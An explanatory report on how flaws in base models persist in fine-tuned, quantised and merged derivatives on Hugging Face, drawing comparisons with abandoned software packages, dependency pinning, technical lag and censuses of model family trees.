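# Unmaintained fine-tuned models on open model hubs and the problem of correcting inherited flaws

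## Derivative models, their maintainers and their flaws

A model hub is a website where people publish and download trained machine-learning models. Hugging Face is the largest, with 1.86 million models when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) surveyed it in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Many of those models are derivatives, which people make by downloading an existing model (the base model, or parent), altering it, and uploading the result under a new name. A flaw in the base model can remain in derivatives that the base model's developer does not control and that perhaps nobody maintains.

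For example, in 2023 the French company Mistral AI released a text-generating model with 7 billion parameters, noting in the *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* that it has no moderation mechanisms. A user called teknium trained that model further on synthetic data and published *OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B*. Four other users built on teknium's model. TheBloke compressed it to run on smaller machines and uploaded the files as *OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B-GGUF*, and mradermacher published a separate set of compressed files under the same title. Weyaxi blended teknium's model with one from Intel to make *OpenHermes-2.5-neural-chat-v3-3-Slerp*, and mlabonne trained teknium's model further to produce *NeuralHermes 2.5*.

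Each owner controls only their own repository. Others can propose changes, but the owner decides whether to accept them. If someone found a serious flaw in Mistral AI's original model, three questions would matter to users of its derivatives: how many derivatives share the flaw, who, if anyone, still maintains them, and whether a correction ever reaches them.

### What a repository holds and what each operation changes

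A repository is a folder of files with a history of changes. Most of teknium's repository is weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which take up about 14.5 GB. The other files are tiny by comparison. A 624-byte configuration file describes the shape of the network, the tokenizer cuts text into the units that the model processes, and a prompt template marks where each speaker's turn in a conversation begins and ends. The template was added in a separate change after the first upload.

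A model card is a description page with some machine-readable fields at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the base_model field holds the parent model's identifier, and the hub either infers the kind of relationship between the two models or uses the one the owner specifies. The four kinds differ in what they do to the weights.

Fine-tuning means further training on new data, which changes some or all of the weights. If θ_base stands for the parent's weights and δ for the total change that training made, then

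θ_child = θ_base + δ.

The repository stores only the sum of the parent's weights and the changes made by fine-tuning. A fine-tune can also have different settings from its parent. For example, DeepSeek's fine-tune of Qwen3-8B has the same architecture as Qwen3-8B but uses the tokenizer configuration of DeepSeek's own R1-0528.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a program loads on top of a separately stored base model. The developer trains only these extra weights and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The common LoRA method keeps adapters small by storing the change to each large table of weights as two much thinner tables, which are multiplied together to produce the change. Hugging Face gives the example of a 6.3 MB adapter weights file for a 350-million-parameter model.

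Quantisation rounds a model's weights to store them with fewer bits, using no new data. TheBloke offered twelve versions of teknium's model, from 3.08 GB at the coarsest rounding to 7.7 GB at the finest. Hugging Face advises developers to consider putting quantised versions in a separate repository, with base_model pointing back to the original.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest merge is a weighted average, (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, where t sets the share of each parent. Weyaxi used a variant called slerp, which follows an arc between the two parents instead of a straight line, and varied t by layer. It goes from 0 to 1 across the attention layers and from 1 to 0 across the feed-forward layers, and is 0.5 for the remaining weights. The two parents expect different prompt templates, so Weyaxi lists both on the model card and recommends teknium's.

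### Why a corrected base leaves its derivatives unchanged

If Mistral AI found a correction c and replaced its weights with θ_base + c, teknium's repository would still hold θ_base + δ. The old base weights are part of every number in the file, and a program that loads teknium's model never contacts Mistral AI's repository. The base_model field produces a link on a web page and has no effect on what the program loads.

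Someone has to compute θ_base + c + δ, test whether the result still works, and upload it. TheBloke would then have to redo the quantisation and Weyaxi the merge, and neither can usefully start until teknium has finished. Even then, people who downloaded the old files would still have them.

Adapters are the exception. As Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains, the loading program reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration file, loads that base, and puts the adapter on top. If the base has changed in the meantime, a fresh download yields θ_base + c + δ without any work by the adapter's owner. (Whether δ still does its job on a base it was not trained with is a separate matter.)

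An adapter receives a correction to its base model only under two conditions. First, the adapter must not specify a fixed revision of the base. In the sample configurations in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the revision field is empty, so the loader uses the current version. Second, the developer must put the correction in the same repository under the same name, which developers often don't do. Mistral AI's model has "v0.1" in its name, and Hugging Face's example of how an owner can point to a newer version links a repository ending in "v3" to another ending in "v4". An adapter with the old name in its configuration will keep loading the old weights.

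An owner can also merge an adapter into the base model and upload the full weights. Hugging Face notes that this may be necessary when users have no access to the base model, and that nobody can separate the weights afterwards. When it comes to receiving fixes, the merged model is no different from an ordinary fine-tune.

### Floating, pinned and copied software

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since most software contains other people's code. A project can obtain that code in three ways, and the choice largely determines whether a later fix reaches the project.

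A floating version lets a project accept a range of versions of a package. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) describes how this works in npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. A project that asks for "^1.2.0" accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. When the package's developer fixes a vulnerability in 1.2.1, the next installation includes the fix automatically. A malicious 1.2.1 would be installed just as promptly, so some security specialists advise against floating versions.

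A project that pins a dependency to version 1.2.0 always gets exactly that version, so it doesn't receive a fix until its developer edits the pin. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) uses the term "stale pin" for a dependency pinned to an outdated version. One of its examples is a Java library that kept an old version of a data-handling package although a compatible upgrade was available. The pin is at least recorded, so a tool can compare it with the list of releases and suggest an update.

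The third way is to copy the code into the project. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 such copies and found that only 4.3% had a documented origin and 2.0% a recorded version. The source was a median of 155 days old when it was copied. The paper cites a flaw in the compression library zlib that remained in a copy in another project, PointCloudLibrary, for nearly nine years. No scanner could connect the copy to the published warning, because nothing in the project recorded that the code came from zlib. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) points out that vulnerable code may keep spreading through copies even after the main project has fixed it.

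An adapter resembles a pinned dependency if it specifies a fixed revision of its base model, and a floating dependency if it doesn't. Full fine-tunes, quantised copies and merges all resemble copied code. They probably make up most derivatives, but the exact share is hard to state because *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes 79% of recorded derivatives to fine-tuning but includes adapters in that figure.

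Copied code is a useful comparison, but inherited flaws are harder to correct in fine-tuned models. A developer who finds an outdated copy of a source file can often paste the new version over it. That may partly explain why He and colleagues found that 47% to 84% of upstream fixes reached copies, which is better than the zlib story suggests. Pasting corrected base weights over a fine-tuned model would erase the fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models are also harder to identify. He and colleagues recognised copies by their identical content, a method that would catch an unaltered re-upload of a model but miss a fine-tune in which every number has shifted slightly. However, a hub gives owners a standard field for the parent's name, which copied source files lack.

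Long dependency chains delay fixes further, for both software and models. GDAL, a widely used library for geographic data, adopted a security fix from an image library three days after its release. He and colleagues estimate that the fix then took at least 61 more days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL, even though GDAL has active maintainers.

### Orphaned, cut-off and finished models

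An orphaned derivative is one that nobody maintains any longer, so if a user reports a flaw, no one who can change the repository will act on it. A cut-off derivative is one whose base model is no longer on the hub, though its own owner may still maintain it. Chen and colleagues use "orphaning" for the loss of a base model, which invites confusion between the two. In weekly snapshots of Hugging Face from March to July 2025, they found that an average of 127 base models disappeared each week, leaving 528 descendants without a traceable line to their origin.

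A cut-off fine-tune still runs because it has its own weights, but its users can no longer compare it with the parent or look up the parent's known problems. A cut-off adapter does not run unless the user has kept a copy of the base. An orphaned model may work well for years, until somebody finds a flaw in it.

Some models go unchanged because they are finished. As of July 2024, the files in TheBloke's repository had not changed in nine months, but they may not have needed to. A quantised copy is a rounded version of fixed weights, so there is little to update as long as teknium's weights stay the same. Weyaxi explicitly retired an older model, *OpenHermes-2.5-neural-chat-v3-2-Slerp*, whose card opens with a notice to use version 3-3 instead.

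A finished model and an orphaned one look the same in the commit history, because neither has any commits after release. Chen and colleagues found that only 8.0% of models had a substantive change after release, not counting documentation edits, but this doesn't show that the other 92% were abandoned. Nor does recent activity show that a model is maintained. The latest change in mradermacher's repository is an automated edit to the model card, which a script can make whether or not anyone is reading the bug reports. Users can tell whether a model is finished or orphaned only when a flaw turns up, by whether anyone responds.

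### Where a flaw can sit

A flaw here means a defect that harms security, safety or correctness. It can occur in four places, and its location determines how much work a correction takes and whether the owner of a derivative has to do any of it.

The first is the files and the code that loads them. Teknium originally uploaded the weights in a format based on pickle, a Python tool for saving data that can run arbitrary code when someone opens the file. A later change added the same weights in safetensors, a format without that weakness, but didn't remove the pickle files. The conversion needs no training and doesn't change the model's behaviour. If the flaw is in the loading program, one fix by its developers covers every model the program opens, provided users install the update. Old files and new programs must remain compatible, though. According to the card for *Mistral 7B v0.1 GGUF*, a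 quantised copy of the base, its files need a version of the loader llama.cpp from 27 August or later.

Flaws can also occur in a model's settings, which include the tokenizer configuration, the prompt template and the defaults for generating text. A wrong template does not damage the weights, but the model then receives conversations in a form it never saw in training, which may worsen its answers or weaken its resistance to manipulation. Among 311 popular text-generation models that support a template, Chen and colleagues found 105 whose model cards did not include one. Correcting a setting means editing a small text file, but each derivative has its own copy. The GGUF format that TheBloke used packs the tokenizer and settings into the same file as the weights, so correcting a template requires uploading a new multi-gigabyte file or telling users to override the old template.

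Flaws in the weights are especially hard to correct. They include a tendency to invent facts, a readiness to help with dangerous requests, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. No one can trace such a flaw to a single line, as they might with a bug in code, because it arises from many weights together. Further training may weaken the flaw, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so a flaw in the parent model is a reason to test the derivative for it, but not proof that the derivative has it.

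Last, the flaw can be in the training data, which may contain false statements, private information or examples planted by an attacker. Correcting a dataset does not fix models that have already learned from it, and anyone who trains on an old copy will reproduce the problem. Two models with no common ancestor can also have the same defect because their developers used the same dataset. A record of parent and child models will not reveal this connection, but model cards that name the dataset would. Teknium's model card names it because of a change that a Hugging Face employee wrote long after the release. Chen and colleagues found no dataset listed for 285 of the 371 sampled models that should have had one.

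## What happens to software that depends on abandoned or insecure packages

Package registries keep dated records of every release, and most software projects list their dependencies in a file, so researchers can measure what happens after a package loses its maintainer or turns out to have a security flaw. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) identified abandoned npm packages, found projects that depended on them, and followed those projects for years. They also ran the same analysis on ordinary updates and security patches, so their results show how reactions to abandonment compare with reactions to a published fix.

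### How many packages lose their maintainers

Miller and colleagues wanted a test for abandonment that would exclude packages that were merely finished. They accepted two kinds of evidence. The first was an explicit notice from the maintainer, who had archived the repository on GitHub, added a "no maintenance intended" badge, or written something like "no longer maintained" near the top of the README, the project's front page. The second was at least two years with ten or more recorded actions a year (commits, comments on issues and so on), followed by two years with none. A model that was uploaded once and then left alone could never show this pattern. The researchers also tried allowing a few commits in the inactive years, but that included too many finished packages that still received occasional maintenance.

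They applied the test to widely used packages. Of the 1,063,835 packages on npm in 2020, 36,164 had reached 10,000 downloads in at least one month. Removing those that shared a repository with other packages, or had too little activity to judge, left 28,100. Maintainers abandoned 4,108 of these, or 15%, between January 2015 and December 2020. The true figure is probably higher, because the silence test needs two years of data on either side of an abandonment, so it could detect only those in the middle two years of the six. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars as the others, so choosing more popular packages would not have helped users avoid abandoned ones.

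Looser tests give much higher figures. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted npm packages as abandoned if they had no release in the previous 12 months, which gave about 496,000 of 801,000, or 62%. The paper describes this as a likely overestimate, since many npm packages are only a few lines long and may never need another change. In PyPI, the main Python registry, it found no evidence that popular packages are less likely to be abandoned.

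*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) counts a library on Maven, the main Java registry, as abandoned after two years without a release. By that definition, 206,768 of 403,048 libraries, about half, were abandoned by September 2024. Roughly a quarter of the libraries created between 2015 and 2021 had stopped publishing releases within a year, and 39.7% to 48.1% within two. Some of the abandoned libraries were probably finished, since 22.8% had been publishing releases for more than two years. Few were likely to resume, though, since only 6.6% of all the libraries had ever gone more than two years between releases.

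I would not read these figures as rival estimates of one quantity, since they use different tests on different populations. — 

The 15% is a conservative count for popular packages, while the Maven and 2019 npm figures cover packages of every kind. Packages that a lot of other software depends on also tend to be maintained. *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 bug reports across 500 of the most depended-on npm packages and found a median response rate of 70% per project.

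### How many projects still depend on them

To find the exposed projects, Miller and colleagues searched World of Code, an archive of nearly all public open-source code. They found 2,046,047 projects that had listed one of the abandoned packages at some point, and checked the histories of 60,000 chosen at random. Of these, 8,305 depended directly on a package when its maintainer abandoned it, and 2,288 of those had at least one commit afterwards. Scaling the sample up to all 2,046,047 projects gives an estimate of about 283,207 exposed projects, of which 78,023 were still active.

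So nearly three quarters of the exposed projects never changed again, and no one was working on them to replace the package. The response rates below cover only the active projects.

An average of 19 active projects depend on each abandoned package. Miller and colleagues were surprised that the number was so low, and suggest that a departing maintainer could contact the affected projects individually. Finding them is difficult because GitHub's list of dependents includes many inactive projects and false matches. The estimate covers only direct dependencies. Many more projects use an abandoned package through another package, and their developers can do little until that package's maintainer acts.

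### How often projects respond

Miller and colleagues counted a project as responding to an abandoned package when it removed the package from its dependency list. Nearly every remedy involves that step, whether the developer switches to an alternative, copies the code or drops the feature. For comparison, they sampled 6,000 ordinary releases, each from a different package, and one security patch from each of 442 packages, and counted installing the new version as a response. They excluded every project whose floating version range already allowed the new release, so the figures cover only cases where a developer had to act.

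| Event | Active projects followed | Responded by September 2023 | Average delay among those that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer abandons the package | 2,288 | 18% | 13.5 months |
| Ordinary update | 7,916 | 17% | 10.5 months |
| Security patch | 3,857 | 44% | 8.5 months |

The delays are averages over the projects that responded, and most did not. The percentages have a weakness too: they treat a project that went quiet after three months the same as one that kept an abandoned package through five years of active development. Miller and colleagues therefore also used survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics for studying how long it takes until an event happens. "Survival" here means that a project has not yet responded. If dᵢ projects respond at time tᵢ, and nᵢ projects were still active and had not responded just before then, the estimated share that has still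 not responded by time t is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over all tᵢ ≤ t.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts each project only until it goes inactive. Suppose that ten projects depend on an abandoned package. Two remove it in month 3, four go inactive in month 6, and one of the remaining four removes it in month 12. A plain count gives 30% removal. The estimator gives S = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.6, where S is the estimated share of projects that have not removed the package by month 12, so the estimated removal rate is 40%.

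The resulting curves show that projects respond to abandonment at about the same pace as to ordinary updates, and to security patches faster and more often. The response rates on the curves are higher than the plain percentages because many projects that never responded had stopped all work. These rates may be somewhat too high. The estimator assumes that projects that went inactive would otherwise have behaved like the rest, but developers close to dropping a project were probably already giving its dependencies less attention.

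Miller and colleagues scored each project on whether it had six basic files, such as a licence and a guide for contributors. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 43% higher odds of removing an abandoned package within two years. Projects that kept their other dependencies current were also more likely to remove one. The number of maintainers, commits from corporate email addresses and the use of dependency-management tools made no statistically significant difference.

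### Floating versions as a delivery channel

The 44% for security patches is not the share of all projects that get patched. In a footnote, Miller and colleagues write that floating versions would account for "an additional 70% immediate security patch updates", and an additional 33% for ordinary updates. They don't specify there what the 70% is a percentage of, but in their discussion section they describe floating versions as automating the reaction to 70% of the patch events they analysed.

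On that reading, 70 of every 100 exposed projects could receive a security patch at once. If developers install it by hand in 44% of the other 30, that adds 13, for a total of about 83, most of them patched automatically. By the same calculation, about 44 of every 100 would receive an ordinary update. The 70% may be a little high, since npm can also record the exact installed versions in a lock file. A project with a lock file may keep the old version until someone updates the file, even if its declared range allows the new one.

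Other evidence also suggests that updates spread largely through automatic delivery. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023) built a server that hides every package version published after a chosen date, then ran npm's installer against it to see what a project would have received on that day. Across 888,294 pairs of an update and a downstream package, 90.09% of the updates arrived immediately with no human action. That figure covers updates of all kinds, and the sample included only downstream packages that were up to date just beforehand, so it probably overstates how often updates arrive immediately across npm as a whole. Pinckney and colleagues also found that about 87% of the dependencies declared in 2022 could accept at least some updates automatically.

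The channel works only if the package's developer labels the fix correctly. Almost all security patches on npm raise just the last part of the version number, which most version ranges accept, but Pinckney and colleagues found 358 exceptions. In the package xmlhttprequest, the one-line fix for a serious code-injection flaw came in a release that changed 892 lines, so developers who wanted only the fix had to accept the other changes too.

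Bad updates spread the same way. A release of ssri, a package for checking file integrity, was meant to fix a flaw that let an attacker slow a program down with a crafted input, but it instead raised the worst-case running time from quadratic to exponential. A package's new maintainer can also be malicious. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recounts how a developer took over event-stream, an npm package, in 2018 and then added code to steal cryptocurrency. The paper recommends that groups of volunteers take over abandoned packages, which would at least give users a known successor.

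### Technical lag

Technical lag is how far an installed dependency is behind the newest available version. In *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt*, Panter and Eisty (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that most measured lag in time or number of versions.

Suppose a developer publishes version 1.2.0 of a package on 1 March, 1.2.1 on 1 April and 1.3.0 on 1 June, and a project still uses 1.2.0 on 1 September. The version lag is two releases. Pinckney and colleagues calculate time lag from the release of the installed version to that of the newest, which gives 92 days. Some researchers instead measure how long an update has been available without being adopted, which gives 153 days, counting from 1 April. If version 1.2.1 fixed a vulnerability, the second measure is more useful because it is how long the project has gone without an available fix.

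Outdated dependencies are common even on npm, where most updates arrive automatically. Pinckney and colleagues found that 63% of packages had at least a quarter of their dependencies out of date. Among packages with any outdated dependency, half had an average lag of 174 days or more. This is compatible with the 90% figure because a package has 168 dependencies on average, counting indirect ones, and new versions of each keep coming out. Blocking a small share of updates is enough to leave most packages with at least one outdated dependency.

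A dependency with low lag can still be unsafe. If the developer in the example quits after version 1.3.0, any project that uses 1.3.0 has a lag of zero from then on, even if someone finds a serious flaw in that version. Zero lag isn't always desirable either, since Panter and Eisty note that nobody may have had time to vet the newest release. They also note that existing measures can't distinguish deliberate delay from neglect.

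One result in their review, on Docker images, is a closer parallel to fine-tuned models. A Docker image is a packaged software environment, and developers usually build one on top of a parent image, whose contents become part of the child. A fix to the parent doesn't reach existing child images until somebody rebuilds them. Nearly 70% of popular child images contained an outdated parent, with a median lag of 5.6 months, and community images lagged more than official ones. This happened even though rebuilding an image is usually automated and needs no retraining.

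### Why developers keep abandoned packages

Many developers keep an abandoned package because it still works. In *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023) interviewed 33 developers who had depended on abandoned packages from npm, PyPI or Composer, a package manager for PHP. Most of the problems the developers described were worries about the future or time spent on a replacement. Several said the abandonment hadn't meaningfully affected them, and none reported an actual security vulnerability from an abandoned dependency. A sample of 33 is too small to show that such vulnerabilities are rare, but the interviews help explain the low removal rate.

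Most of the concrete problems came from changes outside the abandoned package. One team wanted to move its platform from Python 2 to Python 3, but a core dependency did not work on Python 3, so the team had to switch to another library. Switching to a better-maintained alternative was the most common solution. Others copied the code into their own project, which made them responsible for maintaining it. A few tried to take over the package. One developer wrote to a maintainer who had publicly asked for a successor, and got no reply.

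Developers facing the same abandoned package often repeat one another's work. Miller and colleagues give the example of five developers who each need a day to migrate, for a total of five days. If one of them spends a second day writing a guide, the other four need only half a day each, and the total falls to four days. But the person who writes the guide spends an extra day, so each developer has a reason to wait for someone else to write it. Few of the people they interviewed had produced anything like this guide.

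Some developers also don't know that a package is abandoned. In the npm data, projects removed packages with an explicit notice of abandonment at 1.58 times the rate of packages that had gone silent (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This estimate comes from a Cox model, which compares how likely projects are to remove a package at any given moment, after adjusting for the projects' age, size, activity and other characteristics. If 10% of projects had removed a silent package by some date, the model would predict 1 − 0.9^1.58, or about 15%, for a package with a notice.

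The notice may not account for all of that difference. For packages abandoned without a notice, the measured period starts at the last commit, when users could not have known it was the last. The model also adjusts for differences between the dependent projects but not between the packages, and maintainers who post a notice may also recommend a replacement. Still, posting a notice takes a few minutes, so even a smaller true effect would justify it.

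A warning about every abandoned dependency would probably lead developers to ignore the warnings. Miller, He and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Abandabot*, therefore asked 22 maintainers which cases they would want to hear about. Four considerations came up repeatedly:

- how deeply the package is built into the project
- whether good alternatives exist
- how important its function is to the project
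- how much the surrounding software keeps changing

A package that only checks whether a value is an array can go unmaintained for years without trouble, but an unmaintained tool that reads TypeScript code becomes less useful each time the language changes.

The researchers then built a classifier that uses a language model to predict whether a package's abandonment would matter to a project. The model reads the project's files, including up to 50 places where its code uses the package, and scores the four considerations before making its prediction. The researchers tested the classifier with 124 maintainers, using macro-F1, which weights the "matters" and "doesn't matter" cases equally and on which random guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.682 against the maintainers' first judgements and 0.840 after they had seen its reasoning. The researchers treat these scores as lower and upper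 bounds, because people tend to agree with an answer they have been shown.

AI tools may also make it easier to replace a package. Miller (2026), in *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software*, argues that AI agents could find alternatives, write migration guides and help with the migration. But the same tools have added to maintainers' workload. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the networking tool curl, reported that by late 2025 fewer than 5% of the security reports sent to its bug-bounty programme were legitimate, and the project closed the programme. Miller expects more packages to be abandoned if this drives maintainers away.

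### What a patch needs in order to arrive

The patching rates on npm were measured under favourable conditions. Each project in the sample listed the package in a machine-readable file, which is how the researchers found the project and how a security scanner would. Each patch had its own version number, so a project's accepted version range could include it and a scanner could distinguish patched projects from unpatched ones.

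There was also a public advisory stating which versions were vulnerable. Miller and colleagues took their advisories from OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities. But advisories help only if they reach people. In an earlier survey that Miller and colleagues cite, 69% of developers said they had not updated a vulnerable dependency because they didn't know about the vulnerability.

Finally, the update usually took little work. Installing a patch often means changing one line, or nothing at all if the project uses a floating version, while replacing an abandoned package can mean rewriting large parts of a project. This difference is probably one reason 44% of projects installed a patch by hand while only 18% removed an abandoned package. Urgency must also play a part, since a known vulnerability is more pressing than a missing maintainer, but no experiment has separated the effect of urgency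 from that of effort.

More than half of the projects that had to install the patch by hand had not done so by the end of the study, even though they had a name, a version number and an advisory to go by, and the update took little work.

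## The family trees recorded on Hugging Face

The base_model field on a model card is Hugging Face's nearest equivalent to an npm project's dependency list. Anyone who wants to know how many models a flaw may have reached has to start with that field, but many owners leave it blank.

### From a metadata field to a tree

The field can list several parents for a merge, according to Hugging Face's documentation. To build a tree, a researcher downloads the metadata of every public model and draws an arrow from each named parent to its child. A model that has children but names no parent is a root, and its tree includes every model the researcher can reach by following the arrows from it. If every owner in the earlier example filled in the field, Mistral AI's model is a root, teknium's model is its child, and the four models built on teknium's are its grandchildren. "Tree" is a slightly loose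 term because a merge has several parents and may belong to more than one tree.

Chen and colleagues did this for all 1,817,398 models that were public on 25 June 2025. They found 540,838 derivatives: 427,475 fine-tunes and adapters (79.0%), 100,564 quantised copies (18.6%) and 12,799 merges (2.4%). The paper also gives 540,838 as the number of parent–child links, but there should be more links than derivatives because a merge has at least two parents. The figure must be the number of derivatives, since adding the paper's 25,184 roots gives exactly the 566,022 models it places in trees.

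Two other groups took similar censuses. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) used data from July 2024, and *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used data from February 2026.

| Census | Date | Models on the hub | Models with a recorded parent | Share |
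|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | July 2024 | 760,460 | 117,245 | 15.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | June 2025 | 1,817,398 | 540,838 | 29.8% |
| Wei and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,556,240 | 750,495 | 29.4% |

The share roughly doubled in the first year and then stayed level. The counts don't show whether people made proportionally more derivatives that year or owners just got better at naming parent models.

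Unlike Chen and colleagues, Wei and colleagues counted adapters separately. After removing faulty and unclear links, they had 270,177 adapters (41% of derivatives), 243,502 fine-tunes (37%), 124,908 quantised copies (19%) and 14,455 merges (2%). So about 59% of recorded derivatives are full models, which somebody would have to remake after a correction to the base. The true share may be higher, because when a model card named no parent, Wei and colleagues could look up the base in the configuration file for adapters but not for the other types.

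### Many small trees and a few very large ones

Of the 25,184 trees that Chen and colleagues found, 80% contain five models or fewer, and only 117 contain more than 1,000. The ten largest have 182,854 models between them, nearly a third of all models in trees, though this counts a model twice if it belongs to two of them. (The paper's own total of 173,593 is the sum of the first nine.)

The tree of Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32,554 models and was the largest in mid-March 2025. Of these models, 32,497 are direct children of the root and 56 are further down. By early July, the tree had a net gain of only 25 models. This looks like the result of an earlier burst of uploads, perhaps automated, so a tree's size may be a poor guide to how many people use its models. Over the same period, the tree of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest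 Labs, grew from 22,725 models to 32,796 and became the largest.

Mistral AI's model has a deeper tree, with 11,187 models including the root. The root has at most 3,997 direct children, because it isn't among the ten models with the most direct children and the tenth has 3,997. At least 7,189 of the root's 11,186 recorded descendants, or 64%, must therefore be grandchildren or more distant.

Chen and colleagues also counted every chain, or route from a root model to a model with no derivatives, and found 1,008,871, with an average length of 6. These figures make the trees seem deeper than they are, because merges multiply the routes. If a model merges two models that are each merges of two others, four routes lead to it. Merging is the most common step in 48.5% of chains, although merges make up only 2.4% of derivatives.

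Survey counts by Laufer and colleagues give a better idea of typical depth. They left out adapters, quantised copies and merges, and found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune. In 40,922 cases the parent was itself a fine-tune of another model, and in 10,965 of those the grandparent was also a fine-tune. So about 79% of fine-tunes were one step from the top of their tree, and only 6% were three or more steps down.

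IBM's Granite 3.1 had a medium-sized tree of 147 models. The root had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had derivatives, but the tree reached five generations.

The longest chain that Chen and colleagues found has 40 steps. It begins with Command R, a language model from the company Cohere, and ends with command-r-1-layer. Judging by that name, somebody probably removed the network's layers one at a time and uploaded each result. The model cards record all 40 steps as fine-tuning.

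Merges also join trees to one another. Wei and colleagues found that 299,490 models, 43.7% of those in their network, belong to a single connected group that includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. In the 2024 data, the largest group had 28,879 models, about 23% of those with any recorded link. A flaw in BERT couldn't reach every model in the larger group, because flaws pass from parent to child, and two models can end up in the same group just by being combined. The merge label is also broad. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, one of the paper's examples, is recorded as a merge of a language model and an image-reading model, but these are probably separate parts of one system rather than blended weights.

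### A flaw at the root and a flaw halfway down

A flaw in Mistral AI's original weights could have passed to any of the 11,186 recorded descendants, though further training might have removed it. If teknium's training introduced the flaw, only models descended from teknium's could have inherited it.

Chen and colleagues' counts imply that only about 24,500 of the 540,838 derivatives (4.5%) have a recorded derivative of their own, and the February 2026 data give the same percentage. A flaw introduced in a derivative therefore usually stays in one repository, while a flaw in a popular root model may be in thousands.

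The shape of a tree also affects how a correction could spread. If Alibaba corrected Qwen1.5-0.5B, the owners of nearly all its derivatives could start correcting their own models at once, because they built directly on it. The difficulty would be getting so many of them to act. In the Mistral tree, most owners would have to wait for somebody else to correct the intermediate model they built on.

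Long chains make it harder to find where a flaw began. Suppose somebody introduced a flaw at step 20 of the 40-step chain, so that the last 21 models have it. A developer can find the faulty step by testing the model in the middle of the chain, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough for all 41 models if the flaw persists once it appears and every model is still on the hub.

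A merged model can inherit flaws from several parents. One merge, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, lists 65 parents, and a flaw in any of them could be a reason to redo it. Separate trees can also share a flaw. Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as unrelated because each is a root, but Alibaba developed both. If it used the same faulty data for both, the problem could affect about 63,000 models across the two trees.

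A prompt correction at the root would also benefit models that nobody has made yet. Wei and colleagues studied the 29,286 models that have both a parent and at least one derivative. For the 90 days after each one's release, they counted the new models that built on it but not on its parent (X), on its parent but not on it (Z), and on both (Y). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their index is

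(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

It runs from −1, when all new models build on the parent alone, to 1, when all build on the newer model alone. The average was −0.53, so new derivatives mostly start from the parent, which isn't surprising because the parent is often better known. If Black Forest Labs had corrected a flaw in FLUX.1-dev in mid-March 2025, the roughly 10,000 derivatives added by early July could have started from the corrected version.

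### Which of these models people download

Models in family trees make up 31% of the models on the hub and account for 88% of its downloads, according to Chen and colleagues. Models with at least one child account for 82% of all downloads and derivatives for 15%, with some models in both groups. When the researchers divided each chain into thirds, models in the top third averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 for those in the bottom third.

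Raw download counts are unreliable, though, because software often downloads models automatically. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, an old model that few people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by using Hugging Face's internal logs and counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Its data cover 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

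They also hired people to record how each of 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads, was made. Weighted by downloads, 21% were made by supervised fine-tuning (training on example inputs with the desired outputs), 16% by continued pretraining (more of the general training that produced the base), and 4% by quantisation. At least 41% were therefore derivatives, far more than the 15% in Chen and colleagues' data.

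The two studies cover different models and periods, but part of the gap probably comes from unrecorded parents. The annotators also checked research papers and code repositories, so they could identify derivatives whose owners had left the field blank. Their figures for second-generation derivatives are harder to interpret, because the paper attributes 7%, 5% and 4% of downloads to three kinds of second-round training but only 7% to models with two or more rounds.

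A few organisations that repackage other people's work account for a large share of downloads of models less than a year old. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which convert models to run more efficiently or in particular programs, together had over 22% of recent downloads. If a flaw were in the converted files, persuading these three to replace them would probably help users more than contacting thousands of people whose models are little used.

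### How complete the record is

All the tree counts depend on what owners entered. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking parentage, reports that the hub had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026 and that the base_model field is optional and unverified. It cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models have no documented parentage. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the figure doesn't show how many parents are unrecorded.

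To measure the omissions directly, Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 378 models from the most downloaded 10% of text-generation models, a group of 24,686. Two of the researchers independently looked up each model's origin in official documentation, and a third settled disagreements.

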